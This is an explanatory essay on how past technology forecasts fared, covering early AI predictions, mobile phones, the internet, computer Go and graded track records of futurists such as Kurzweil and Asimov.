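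Minsky denied making his most notorious forecast. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, which meant by 1978 at the latest. Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article, including that Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said Darrach described demonstrations that never took place, and that Darrach got Alan Turing's first name wrong. The quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky, though nobody can now prove what he said.

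Darrach also claimed that the other AI researchers he asked all expected such a machine, many of them within 15 years. The 67 British and American computer scientists in a 1972 survey, which Muehlhauser reports, were more cautious. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first group was wrong by 1992, but the largest group expected to wait until after 2022. Some optimists were also moving their dates back. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, but by 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" for about 1994.

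### Why working programs misled their makers

Researchers in machine translation made the same mistake as the chess programmers. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of those researchers, whom Dreyfus quotes, recalled that people solved so many problems in the first year or so that a working system seemed close. The solved problems were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. Sensible people do the easy parts first, so the share of problems solved overstates the share of the work done. American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the following ten years without getting a system that translated well.

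Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, made a similar but shorter-range forecast. In 1960 he wrote that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were not. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, calls this mistake the "first-step fallacy". People see a simple program work and conclude that more progress of the same kind will lead to a useful, intelligent machine.

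The early programs also left out perception, because programmers gave them problems already written in symbols. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec, a roboticist, attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. Because people find seeing effortless, they hadn't noticed how much work their brains do to see.

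Some researchers suspected the problem early. *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964) quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who pointed out that people often don't know how they recognise a pattern, which left programmers unable to write down the rule. Common sense was just as hard to write down. Darrach, though a poor witness, reports a good example from Papert, who said it took a page of instructions to tell a computer that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch.

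Moravec knew about this difficulty but still underestimated it. In the same article he forecast that general-purpose robots able to find and handle most everyday objects would arrive between 2000 and 2010, perhaps with a housecleaning program included. No such robot was on sale by 2010. He had worked out how much computing power a robot would need and when computers would provide it, and he seems to have expected the software to follow soon after.

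The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, put most of their effort into reasoning. They wanted to combine a logic-based programming language with new hardware that could draw inferences from masses of stored knowledge very quickly. They also aimed to build machines that people could talk to. The jacket of a book about the project, quoted in The New York Review of Books, promised machines that could "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments" and understand written and spoken language. After ten years the project had produced working parallel computers and software for them, but nothing that understood ordinary language. Systems that did so reached the public around 2022 or 2023, about thirty years after the project ended. They had learned from enormous amounts of text rather than from rules of logic written by experts.

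### Driverless cars and radiologists

By the 2010s, computers could learn to recognise objects from examples, and forecasters turned to jobs that depend on sight, such as driving. In 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial use by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have driverless taxis the next year, at least where regulators allowed them. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Tesla began selling rides in Austin in June 2025, about five years late, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car.

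Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Anyone who had predicted driverless taxis somewhere by 2020 was right. By late 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers in several large American cities, and companies such as Baidu ran similar services in China. But these cars work in areas the companies have chosen and prepared. Nobody has yet built one that can go wherever a human driver can, so general self-driving, forecast for about 2020, is at least six years late.

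A good demonstration drive says little about how much work is left. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, the chance that it would get through a given distance without a fatal crash would be

chance of no fatal crash = e^(−miles driven ÷ 100 million)

After ten million miles, the chance of a clean record would still be about 90%, so such a record is weak evidence that the car is safe. It takes about 300 million miles to bring the chance down to 5%. Testers can get an answer sooner by counting less serious accidents, but the same principle applies. Most miles are easy, and a short test will probably miss the rare events that make driving difficult.

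Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made much of this progress possible, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten. Deep learning means training large artificial neural networks on examples, and such networks were already very good at classifying photographs.

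By 2021 no program could read the full range of scans as well as a radiologist, so the five-year version failed. The ten-year version, due in late 2026, is harder to judge because programs had by then matched or beaten specialists on some kinds of scan. The advice was clearly wrong, since hospitals still needed radiologists in 2026 and a student who followed it gave up a good career. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also choose which scan to order, carry out procedures and discuss the findings with other doctors, so even a program that read images perfectly would do only part of the job. Hospitals can also be slow to adopt a program that works.

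### What a bold forecast earns

A bold forecast can benefit the person who makes it even if it turns out to be false. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This is fairly strong evidence, because he had taken part himself. Bold forecasts can also benefit other researchers, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did even though it fell short of what Japan had promised. After Japan announced it, American companies set up a research consortium to compete with it, and Britain restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s.

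Hans Berliner, a chess master who became a computer scientist, laughed at Simon's 1957 prediction because he knew how weak the program was. In a recollection on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Berliner says Simon always answered that such predictions pushed the field toward important goals. Simon may have been right, but if so, the forecast served partly to motivate researchers, and listeners should have given its date less weight.

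Forecasters can also be rewarded with publicity. In his 4 December 1995 column for the trade magazine *InfoWorld*, Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the networking technology Ethernet, predicted that the internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse" (The 1995 Blog, 2015). His reasons, which Elon University has collected, included that parts of the network were already failing under heavy traffic and that he thought flat monthly fees could never pay for enough new capacity. He was predicting a breakdown rather than an invention, but he too generalized from a small case, the local overloads, to the whole network. Companies kept adding capacity, the network kept growing, and the collapse never came, so his error can't be measured in years.

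In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) told network engineers how he had kept his promise to eat the column in which he predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. He ate it from a bowl with a spoon in front of about a thousand people at a conference, and cheerfully admitted that he did it for publicity. He conceded that he had been wrong about 1996, but attributed this to luck and stood by his story. A reader on the engineers' mailing list, NANOG, checked the original column and found that it never defined a collapse, so Metcalfe could have claimed success after any sufficiently bad outage.

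Such rewards can't explain every case, though. McCarthy and the three specialists who joined him had nothing to gain from exaggerating to Levy, and they bet their own money that a program would beat him by 1978, so they seem to have believed their prediction.

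## Computing predictions that expected too little

People who think experts underrate new technology like to quote three heads of computer companies, though the evidence for all three quotations is poor. Supposedly, Thomas Watson of IBM saw a world market for about five computers, Bill Gates of Microsoft said 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, and Ken Olsen of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home. Better-documented forecasts of mobile phones, the internet and computer Go were also far too low, and most came with reasons that readers can check.

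### Watson, Gates and Olsen

The usual date for Watson's remark is 1943. His biographer Kevin Maney, cited in Bott (2005), doubts that he ever made it, and a biography from the IEEE Computer Society calls it "probably apocryphal". IBM's explanation, which Freakonomics takes from the Yale Book of Quotations, is that people misunderstood a stockholders' meeting in 1953. Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told the meeting that IBM had shown the plans for its 701 computer to about 20 likely customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18.

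Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) suggests another origin. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, said it was very possible that one machine could solve all the problems "demanded of it from the whole country".

Both men expected too little, though less absurdly than in the legend. IBM had to double the 701's monthly rent to cover its costs, and History of Computer Communications reports that Watson Jr. was amazed when customers paid it. Darwin seems to have counted the calculations people wanted done in 1946, when calculating was slow and expensive, but people ask for many more once it is cheap.

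The 640K remark refers to the memory, in kilobytes, that programs could use on early IBM personal computers. It is usually dated to 1981, but O'Toole (2010), in *640K ought to be enough for anyone*, traced the wording only as far back as January 1990. Gates denied it to Bloomberg in 1996, according to StorageNewsletter's *640K Ought to Be Enough fo Anybody*, and said nobody in computing would call any amount of memory enough for all time. A question-and-answer thread, *did bill gates say 640k ought to be enough for everyone*, quotes a recorded talk from 1989 in which Gates recalled thinking in 1981 that 640K would leave enough room for ten years, but said it became a real problem after about six. If he remembered correctly, his estimate was about four years too long.

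A better-sourced remark about memory appears in *The first decade of personal computing*, where Ahl (1984) recalls Mike Markkula of Apple telling him in April 1977 that 4K for the user was "more than adequate".

David Ahl, who once worked at DEC, is also the source of the Olsen quotation. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traces it to a 1984 collection of mistaken predictions, which took it from a 1982 interview with Ahl. According to the collection, Olsen made the remark at a 1977 meeting of the World Future Society, but nobody has found a record of it from that time. In 2000 Olsen explained that he had objected only to a computer that ran the household, such as one that needed to know about every midnight snack to plan the meals. He had kept computers at home, and his wife played Scrabble on them. Snopes accepts this account and classifies the usual story as a legend.

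That may be too generous. Olsen gave his explanation more than twenty years later, when the remark had long been an embarrassment. Ahl also remembered proposing a personal computer to DEC's management and Olsen objecting that he didn't see why people would want one at home. If Ahl remembered correctly, Olsen meant roughly what people think he meant. Nobody can settle it now, because the evidence is the two men's conflicting memories.

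A sceptic had some excuse in 1977. Ahl's magazine, *Creative Computing*, carried advertisements from only two sellers of application software that December. Ahl thought the first program that justified buying a computer was the spreadsheet VisiCalc, which its makers showed in 1979. Olsen may have made the same kind of mistake again in 1983. O'Toole found a *Business Week* passage, which he had not yet checked against the printed page, where Olsen expects the personal computer to "fall flat on its face" in offices because people there want to share files. Olsen was right that they wanted to, but he wrongly assumed that only DEC's larger shared machines would let them. Companies instead connected personal computers in local networks.

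### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

In the early 1980s AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, had a forecast that the United States would have about 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. The FCC, the country's telecommunications regulator, counted 109.5 million at the end of that year, or about 39% of the population. That was about 120 times the forecast. The number of subscribers had passed a million in 1987, about 13 years earlier than forecast.

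Sources disagree about who made the forecast. Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier* attributes it to McKinsey, the consultants AT&T hired in 1980. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* (August 1993) mentions only "a consultant's study". Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing in about 1994, credit AT&T's Bell Labs. According to WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, the number appeared in projections that AT&T filed with the regulator. The newsletter So What? instead presents it as a forecast for the whole world.

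Several of these accounts could be true at once, if McKinsey did the study and AT&T then filed the result. But no one seems to have found the original document, so the number is more trustworthy than the attribution to McKinsey. The version about the whole world is probably a later mistake, since the accounts from the early 1990s are about the United States.

The number is also believable because others in the industry made similar guesses. RCR Wireless' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN'T* (1999) reports that many early forecasters assumed only 1 or 2 percent of people would ever subscribe. In early 1984 Donald Porter, a marketing director at a telephone company, predicted more than two million subscribers by the end of the century, a figure that sounded boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless.

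| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast for the United States | Outcome | Times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T or its consultants | About 1980 | 0.9 million in 2000 | 109.5 million | 122 |
| Many early analysts | Early 1980s | Under 1 million in 1990 | 5.3 million | At least 5 |
| Donald Porter | 1984 | Over 2 million in 2000 | 109.5 million | Up to 55 |
| Industry analysts | 1993 | 25 million in 1997 | 55 million | 2.2 |

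Motorola's forecast is the best documented. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* cites a November 1980 trade magazine that gave the forecast as a total of 207,399 phones in ten large markets in 2000. *Time* compares this with the national total of 109 million, which isn't quite fair, but those ten markets alone must have had tens of millions. Motorola had built the first handheld cellular phone, so ignorance of the technology can't explain the error.

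The reasons So What? reports for the AT&T forecast were all true when it was made: handsets were bulky, batteries were poor, coverage was patchy and calls cost too much. An executive told RCR Wireless that a portable phone of 1985 was the size and shape of a very large lunch bucket and cost $2,500. But a forecast for 2000 depended on what phones would cost by then. Sheth and Sisodia report that a handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s, and that ten years later the cheapest cost less than $100 and many were free with a contract. The average monthly bill fell from $197 to about $70. As *Time* points out, Motorola could not have known in 1980 that the government would break up AT&T and far more competition would follow.

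Much of the improvement came from outside the telephone industry. In 1947, an engineer at Bell Labs described a cellular system, which divides a city into small areas, each with its own transmitter, so that many callers can use the same frequencies. American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025) explains that passing a moving caller from one area to the next without a break required fast computers. Handheld phones also needed silicon chips and better batteries. Anyone who studied only telephones would have missed most of the advances that later made them small and cheap.

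The low number of existing customers was misleading too. In 1976 AT&T's older mobile system in New York had room for only 545 subscribers, according to Reason. New customers could wait years for a place, and some never got one, according to the National Academies. The number of subscribers was limited by how many radio channels the regulator had allowed, so it was almost useless as a measure of how many people wanted a mobile phone.

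AT&T got a very different answer when it asked people to imagine the mature product. In its 1991 study, which Tech Insider's *AT&T survey of demand for wireless communications* reproduces, over half of American households were interested in a pocket-sized phone that worked almost anywhere. The estimate assumed that such services had already been widely available for ten years. People can say yes in a survey without spending any money, so this isn't strong evidence of what they would pay for, but it was much closer to the outcome than 900,000.

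The forecast was expensive for AT&T. The *Los Angeles Times* says it apparently persuaded executives to play down mobile phones, and they let the regional telephone companies take the business when AT&T was split up in 1984. Craig McCaw, who owned a small cable television company, found the same projections in 1981 and thought they were promising. He borrowed heavily to buy licences, using AT&T's figures to convince the banks. In 1993 AT&T agreed to buy his company for $12.6 billion.

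### Stoll and Krugman on the internet

In February 1995 *Newsweek* published an essay on the internet by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer well known for tracking down a computer hacker. He had used computer networks for two decades and was tired of the hype. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. He also dismissed online shopping, asking why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

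Stoll's evidence was a fair description of the internet in early 1995. He had tried to look up the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and spent fifteen minutes sorting through useless files. People had no trustworthy way to send money online, and nobody wanted to read on a laptop at the beach. But Amazon opened its online bookshop that July, and AltaVista, a fast search engine covering much of the web, followed in December. Netscape was already building encryption for card payments into its browser. Stoll had treated the faults of an early version as permanent, and people were fixing some of them as he wrote.

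Stoll gave no dates, so his error can't be measured in years. He was right to mock enthusiasts who promised that shops would become obsolete, since online sales still made up only about a sixth of American retail in the mid-2020s. He did worse on newspapers, whose weekday circulation in the United States fell from about 58 million in 1995 to about 21 million in 2022. In 2010 he called the essay a "howler".

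The economist Paul Krugman did give a date. In *Red Herring*, a technology magazine, he wrote in June 1998 that the growth of the internet would slow drastically and that by 2005 or so its effect on the economy would clearly be "no greater than the fax machine's". In ten years, he added, the phrase "information economy" would sound silly. His target was Metcalfe's law, named after the same Bob Metcalfe who ate his column. The law concerns the number of possible connections in a network of n people:

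possible connections = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten people have 45 possible connections and a hundred have 4,950, so enthusiasts argued that the internet's value would grow roughly with the square of the number of users, a rule known as Metcalfe's law. Krugman replied that most people have nothing to say to each other. This is a good objection to the law, because most of those connections are worthless, but it doesn't show that the internet is worth little. People also used it to search, shop and publish, none of which depends on most people having something to say to each other.

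About 190 million people were online in 1998 and about a billion in 2005. The percentage growth rate slowed, as it must when a technology runs out of new users, but more people joined each year. The forecast was very hard to defend by 2005, although it can't be scored exactly because nobody had agreed on how to measure the fax machine's effect on the economy.

Krugman's later account of the line is partly mistaken. In 2013 he told *Business Insider* that it came from a playful piece for the *New York Times Magazine*, written as if by someone looking back from a century ahead, and that he claimed no expertise in technology. He did write such a piece in 1996, but the fax comparison comes from the 1998 article, a straightforward commentary headlined "Why most economists' predictions are wrong". He later told a fact-checker that he had been trying to be provocative and got it wrong, which seems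 a better explanation.

### Ballmer on the iPhone

In April 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, told *USA Today* that there was "no chance" of it getting any significant market share. He guessed that Apple might sell 2 or 3 percent of all mobile phones. His main reason was the price, which was $500 even with a contract. In an earlier interview, he had said that the phone wouldn't appeal to business customers because it had no keyboard.

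Ballmer's number was right for about three years. The iPhone had roughly 2% of the world market in 2009 and a little over 3% in 2010, then passed 10% by 2015. Its share of the industry's profits was much larger. Ballmer's mistake was to assume that the price wouldn't change. Apple cut it by $200 on the main model within ten weeks, and in July 2008 it released a new model for $199 with a contract, because the telephone companies paid much of the cost and recovered it through monthly bills. Ballmer said in 2016 that he wished he had thought of that. Apple also opened its App Store in July 2008, and other companies then kept making the phone more useful.

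Ballmer also said he would rather have Microsoft's software on 60% to 80% of phones than Apple's small share. The plan was sound, but Google, not Microsoft, carried it out. By the mid-2010s, Google's Android ran on about 80% of new smartphones, while Microsoft's software had almost disappeared from them.

### Computer Go

Go programs were still weak when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Go players place stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and a typical turn offers about 250 legal moves, too many to search through as Deep Blue did. In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom how long it would take a program to beat a top player on equal terms. His program, Crazy Stone, had just beaten a professional who gave it a head start of four stones. Coulom said maybe ten years, and that he didn't like making predictions.

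The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave about the same figure in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or rank, a year, and he reasoned that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. This was about eight years before the expected date of 2024.

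Earlier programs judged a position mainly by playing out thousands of partly random games from it and counting the wins. AlphaGo kept this kind of search but added neural networks. DeepMind trained one network on about 30 million positions from human games to suggest good moves, then improved it by having it play versions of itself. Another network learned from these self-play games to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo could therefore ignore most of the 250 moves and judge a position without playing it out to the end.

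The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on more than a thousand processors, and the extra computing power helped. But a version on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against the other leading Go programs, so most of the improvement came from the new method.

Bostrom was right that the older programs were improving by about one dan a year, but someone who extended that trend perfectly would still have been about eight years late. The analysts who in 1993 expected 25 million American mobile subscribers by 1997 instead underestimated the existing trend. There were about 13 million subscribers at the time, so they were assuming growth of about 18% a year. Sheth and Sisodia give actual growth of 32% in 1992 and 46% in 1993, and even 32% a year would have brought the total to nearly 40 million. People often misjudge exponential growth, but these analysts could have made a much better forecast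 from the figures they had, without foreseeing any invention.

Even a careful study of old Go programs' ranks would not have revealed AlphaGo. A forecaster could only have allowed for the chance that somebody would find a better method, by giving some probability to 2016 even if 2024 looked most likely. Coulom's "maybe" allowed for an earlier date, but he didn't say how likely he thought one was.

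Lee Sedol had far more evidence and still expected too little. He had seen AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, and before his own match he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He was probably right that he could have beaten the October version, but DeepMind had five more months to improve it.

Neural networks had been winning competitions to classify photographs since 2012, and a Go board is fairly similar to a small picture. In December 2014, seven months after Coulom's estimate, researchers in Edinburgh and a team from Toronto and Google separately published networks that predicted the moves of strong human players. The better one chose the expert's move 55% of the time. These results gave anyone still expecting to wait ten years good reason to predict an earlier date.

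## What graded track records of technology forecasts show

People remember the forecasts about chess champions, mobile phones and the collapsing internet because most of them failed strikingly, so counting them can't show how often forecasters are wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 technology forecasts come true. If writers keep repeating one in ten of the failures, because they are funny, but only one in a hundred of the successes, a collector will find 40 failures and 6 successes. Forecasters will seem to be wrong 87% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

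Some of the selection happens before publication. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Disappointment in the Future* (2008) argued that publishers choose from a wide range of would-be prophets and prefer the most exciting, who tend to expect fast change based on strange assumptions. Selection can also make a forecaster look more accurate, since a futurist who gets 4% of 500 predictions right still has 20 successes to advertise. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked how good past thinkers were at prediction without selecting those who became famous for being right.

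Measuring the error rate of forecasts requires choosing them without regard to how they came out, for example by taking every prediction in a book, and grading them all by the same rule. Only a few people have done this for technology.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges from industry and universities grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each judge rated each forecast 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About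 45% of the forecasts passed.

This rule is stricter than it looks. If seven judges said "Okay" and the eighth said "Not Yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. It would have passed if one of the seven had said "Bingo" instead. The judges also disagreed a good deal, especially about vague entries such as new techniques for keeping fit, so a different panel could easily have arrived at 35% or 55%.

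Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were right in computers and communications, while fewer than half were right in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months at a time and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributed the difference to computing's long-lasting trends of rising capability and falling cost, which meant more people could afford to try new things with it. Anyone who expected medicine and transport to advance as fast as electronics would have been far too optimistic.

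Muehlhauser thinks it is hard to say whether 45% is good, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was. It would be poor if most of the hundred innovations were already working in laboratories, but impressive if most experts would have laughed at them.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they considered all hundred innovations on the first list likelier than that, they gave each a chance above 83%, yet fewer than half arrived. Muehlhauser considers gentler readings but finds this one more convincing, and the second list makes it hard to reject.

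In 2013 Fye and colleagues used a larger and more mixed collection of technology forecasts, including some from government documents, to study what accurate forecasts have in common. Of the nine features they tested, only the method and the forecast horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, while experts were best at naming things that eventually happened. The forecast dates were about as likely to be too late as too early.

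That last result seems to conflict with *Futurism's Track Record*, which reports the impression, based on reading many old predictions, that futurists judge well what is feasible but are often too optimistic about when. Both could be right, because a futurist with a book to sell has more reason than a government planner to prefer an early date.

### Kurzweil and his graders

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts have probably been graded more than any other futurist's. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in great detail. He argued that technology improves exponentially, and at an increasing rate, so he expected large advances in both decades.

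Kurzweil was the first to grade his predictions for 2009. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he told a blogger in January 2010 that he had made 108 of them in a book, and that 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. In October, he published an item-by-item review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), which counted 147 predictions from the same book and rated 127 of them correct or essentially correct.

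In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. He repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded the predictions on a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy.

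| Grader | Predictions | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, grading generously | 31 for 2009 | 29% |
| The same commenter, grading strictly | 31 for 2009 | 6% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | About 24% |
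| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% |

Most of the spread comes from how the graders interpreted the predictions, and little of it from the commenter grading a year early, in December 2008. For instance, Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. He defended this as correct because some such displays existed and he had never said they would be common. But some pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so on his reading the prediction was already true when he made it. A strict grader assumes that he was forecasting a change, looks for ordinary people wearing the glasses in 2009, and marks the prediction wrong.

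Kurzweil's prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" was harder to defend. He said that many if not most chips were already built in stacked layers. IEEE Spectrum replied that three-dimensional chips were a niche product, citing a 2008 market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the market outside memory chips by 2015. The two disagreed about the state of the industry as well as the meaning of "commonly", and Kurzweil seems to have been wrong.

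Scores also depend on how a text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* had marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of one out of two. But the second half only describes how far intelligent roads would have spread. Someone who treats the sentence as one prediction would score it zero out of one.

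None of these scores reflects how hard the predictions were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore whether a statement was trivial, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. They agreed unanimously on only five statements, rating all of them false, and these were mainly about convincing virtual reality. Luu found that Kurzweil's successes were mostly safe predictions, such as continued economic growth, so they are weak evidence for the theory behind his bold ones.

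Luu also objected to how people had read the volunteers' results. The percentages are shares of all the individual ratings, so "12% true" doesn't mean that 12% of the predictions came true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction about 2019, only three of the 105 came out closest to "true". But averaging can be harsh too, because a prediction that 80% of the volunteers call true and 20% call false averages 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". The volunteers supplied about 86% of the possible ratings for 2019, so skipped questions can't have distorted those totals much, but the ratings for 2009 were far sparser.

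A prediction graded "false" may have come true ten years late or may still show no sign of coming true. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who skimmed the 2019 predictions after that date had passed, thought that several about software, including speech recognition and translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. Kurzweil had also expected accurate dictation software and translating telephones by 2009, so those two forecasts, made about ten years ahead, were roughly ten years late. He expected carbon nanotube chips to dominate by 2019, but they hadn't replaced silicon by 2026. Another reader, working from the list in Yudkowsky's post, gave Kurzweil six out of seven on purely technical predictions but only five out of 24 on those that also required people to adopt the technology.

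### Why Luu and Karnofsky disagree

In 2022, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Luu each tried to judge the track record of futurists as a group. Karnofsky concluded that it was fine, and Luu that it was dreadful.

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough and definite enough to check. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, Kurzweil 7%, and Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, 10%. Several others had made too few checkable predictions to give a reliable percentage, but hardly any of those predictions had come true. Toffler's predictions were mostly too vague to score, though Luu noticed that he tended to pick trends that were about to stop, such as the rise in top travelling speeds.

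Luu blamed the futurists' poor records on a habit of applying one big idea to every subject without knowing much about any of them. Dixon, for example, saw correctly that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Luu contrasted the futurists with people who knew their field well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right over five to ten years. But Luu acknowledged choosing these better forecasters from memory because they had good records, which is the kind of selection Cowen warned about. The evidence that expertise improves forecasts is therefore weaker than the evidence that the futurists forecast badly.

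Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else, so he chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a consultancy, went through about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions it found. Karnofsky counted only predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without the ambiguous | Share right if the ambiguous count as wrong | Right among difficult predictions |
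|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. In the same set of predictions, he said ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions, those the graders considered well beyond the conventional wisdom of the time, than they did overall. They may have been at their best when they were being original, but people who know how things turned out may also be poor judges of what used to be difficult.

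Luu and Karnofsky graded different people answering different questions. Kurzweil's predictions were dated ten or twenty years ahead and included many details, any of which could make them wrong. Most of the Big Three's predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. An undated prediction of something feasible has decades in which to come true. Karnofsky's percentages are therefore mainly evidence about whether thoughtful people can predict what technology will make possible, and only weak evidence about whether they can predict when.

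The two also applied different standards. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, whereas Luu counts them as misses. Luu would not have scored several statements that Arb marked right, such as a remark that computers "may well" foster creativity, because nothing could have shown them to be false. Readers of Karnofsky's essay disputed other grades. One objected that Arb had given Heinlein credit for predicting that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, but the reader still thought it was a clear miss. The same reader thought Arb had been too hard on Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel was much less than fifty years away, which Arb had marked wrong because the context suggested trips for ordinary people.

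Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, used a language model to grade the predictions in one Asimov article with Arb's scoring rule. The model gave the same score as Arb on seven of ten matching predictions, and its scores were generally harsher. A second grader can therefore change the result noticeably even when using the same rule.

Counting the ambiguous cases as wrong would lower Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, still far above Kaku's 3%. Reading every prediction more strictly would lower it further, but most of the remaining difference probably comes from the forecasters and their questions. Kurzweil is the only futurist both graders examined, and their assessments of him were much closer. Karnofsky called Kurzweil's record between mediocre and fine, and "too aggressive overall".

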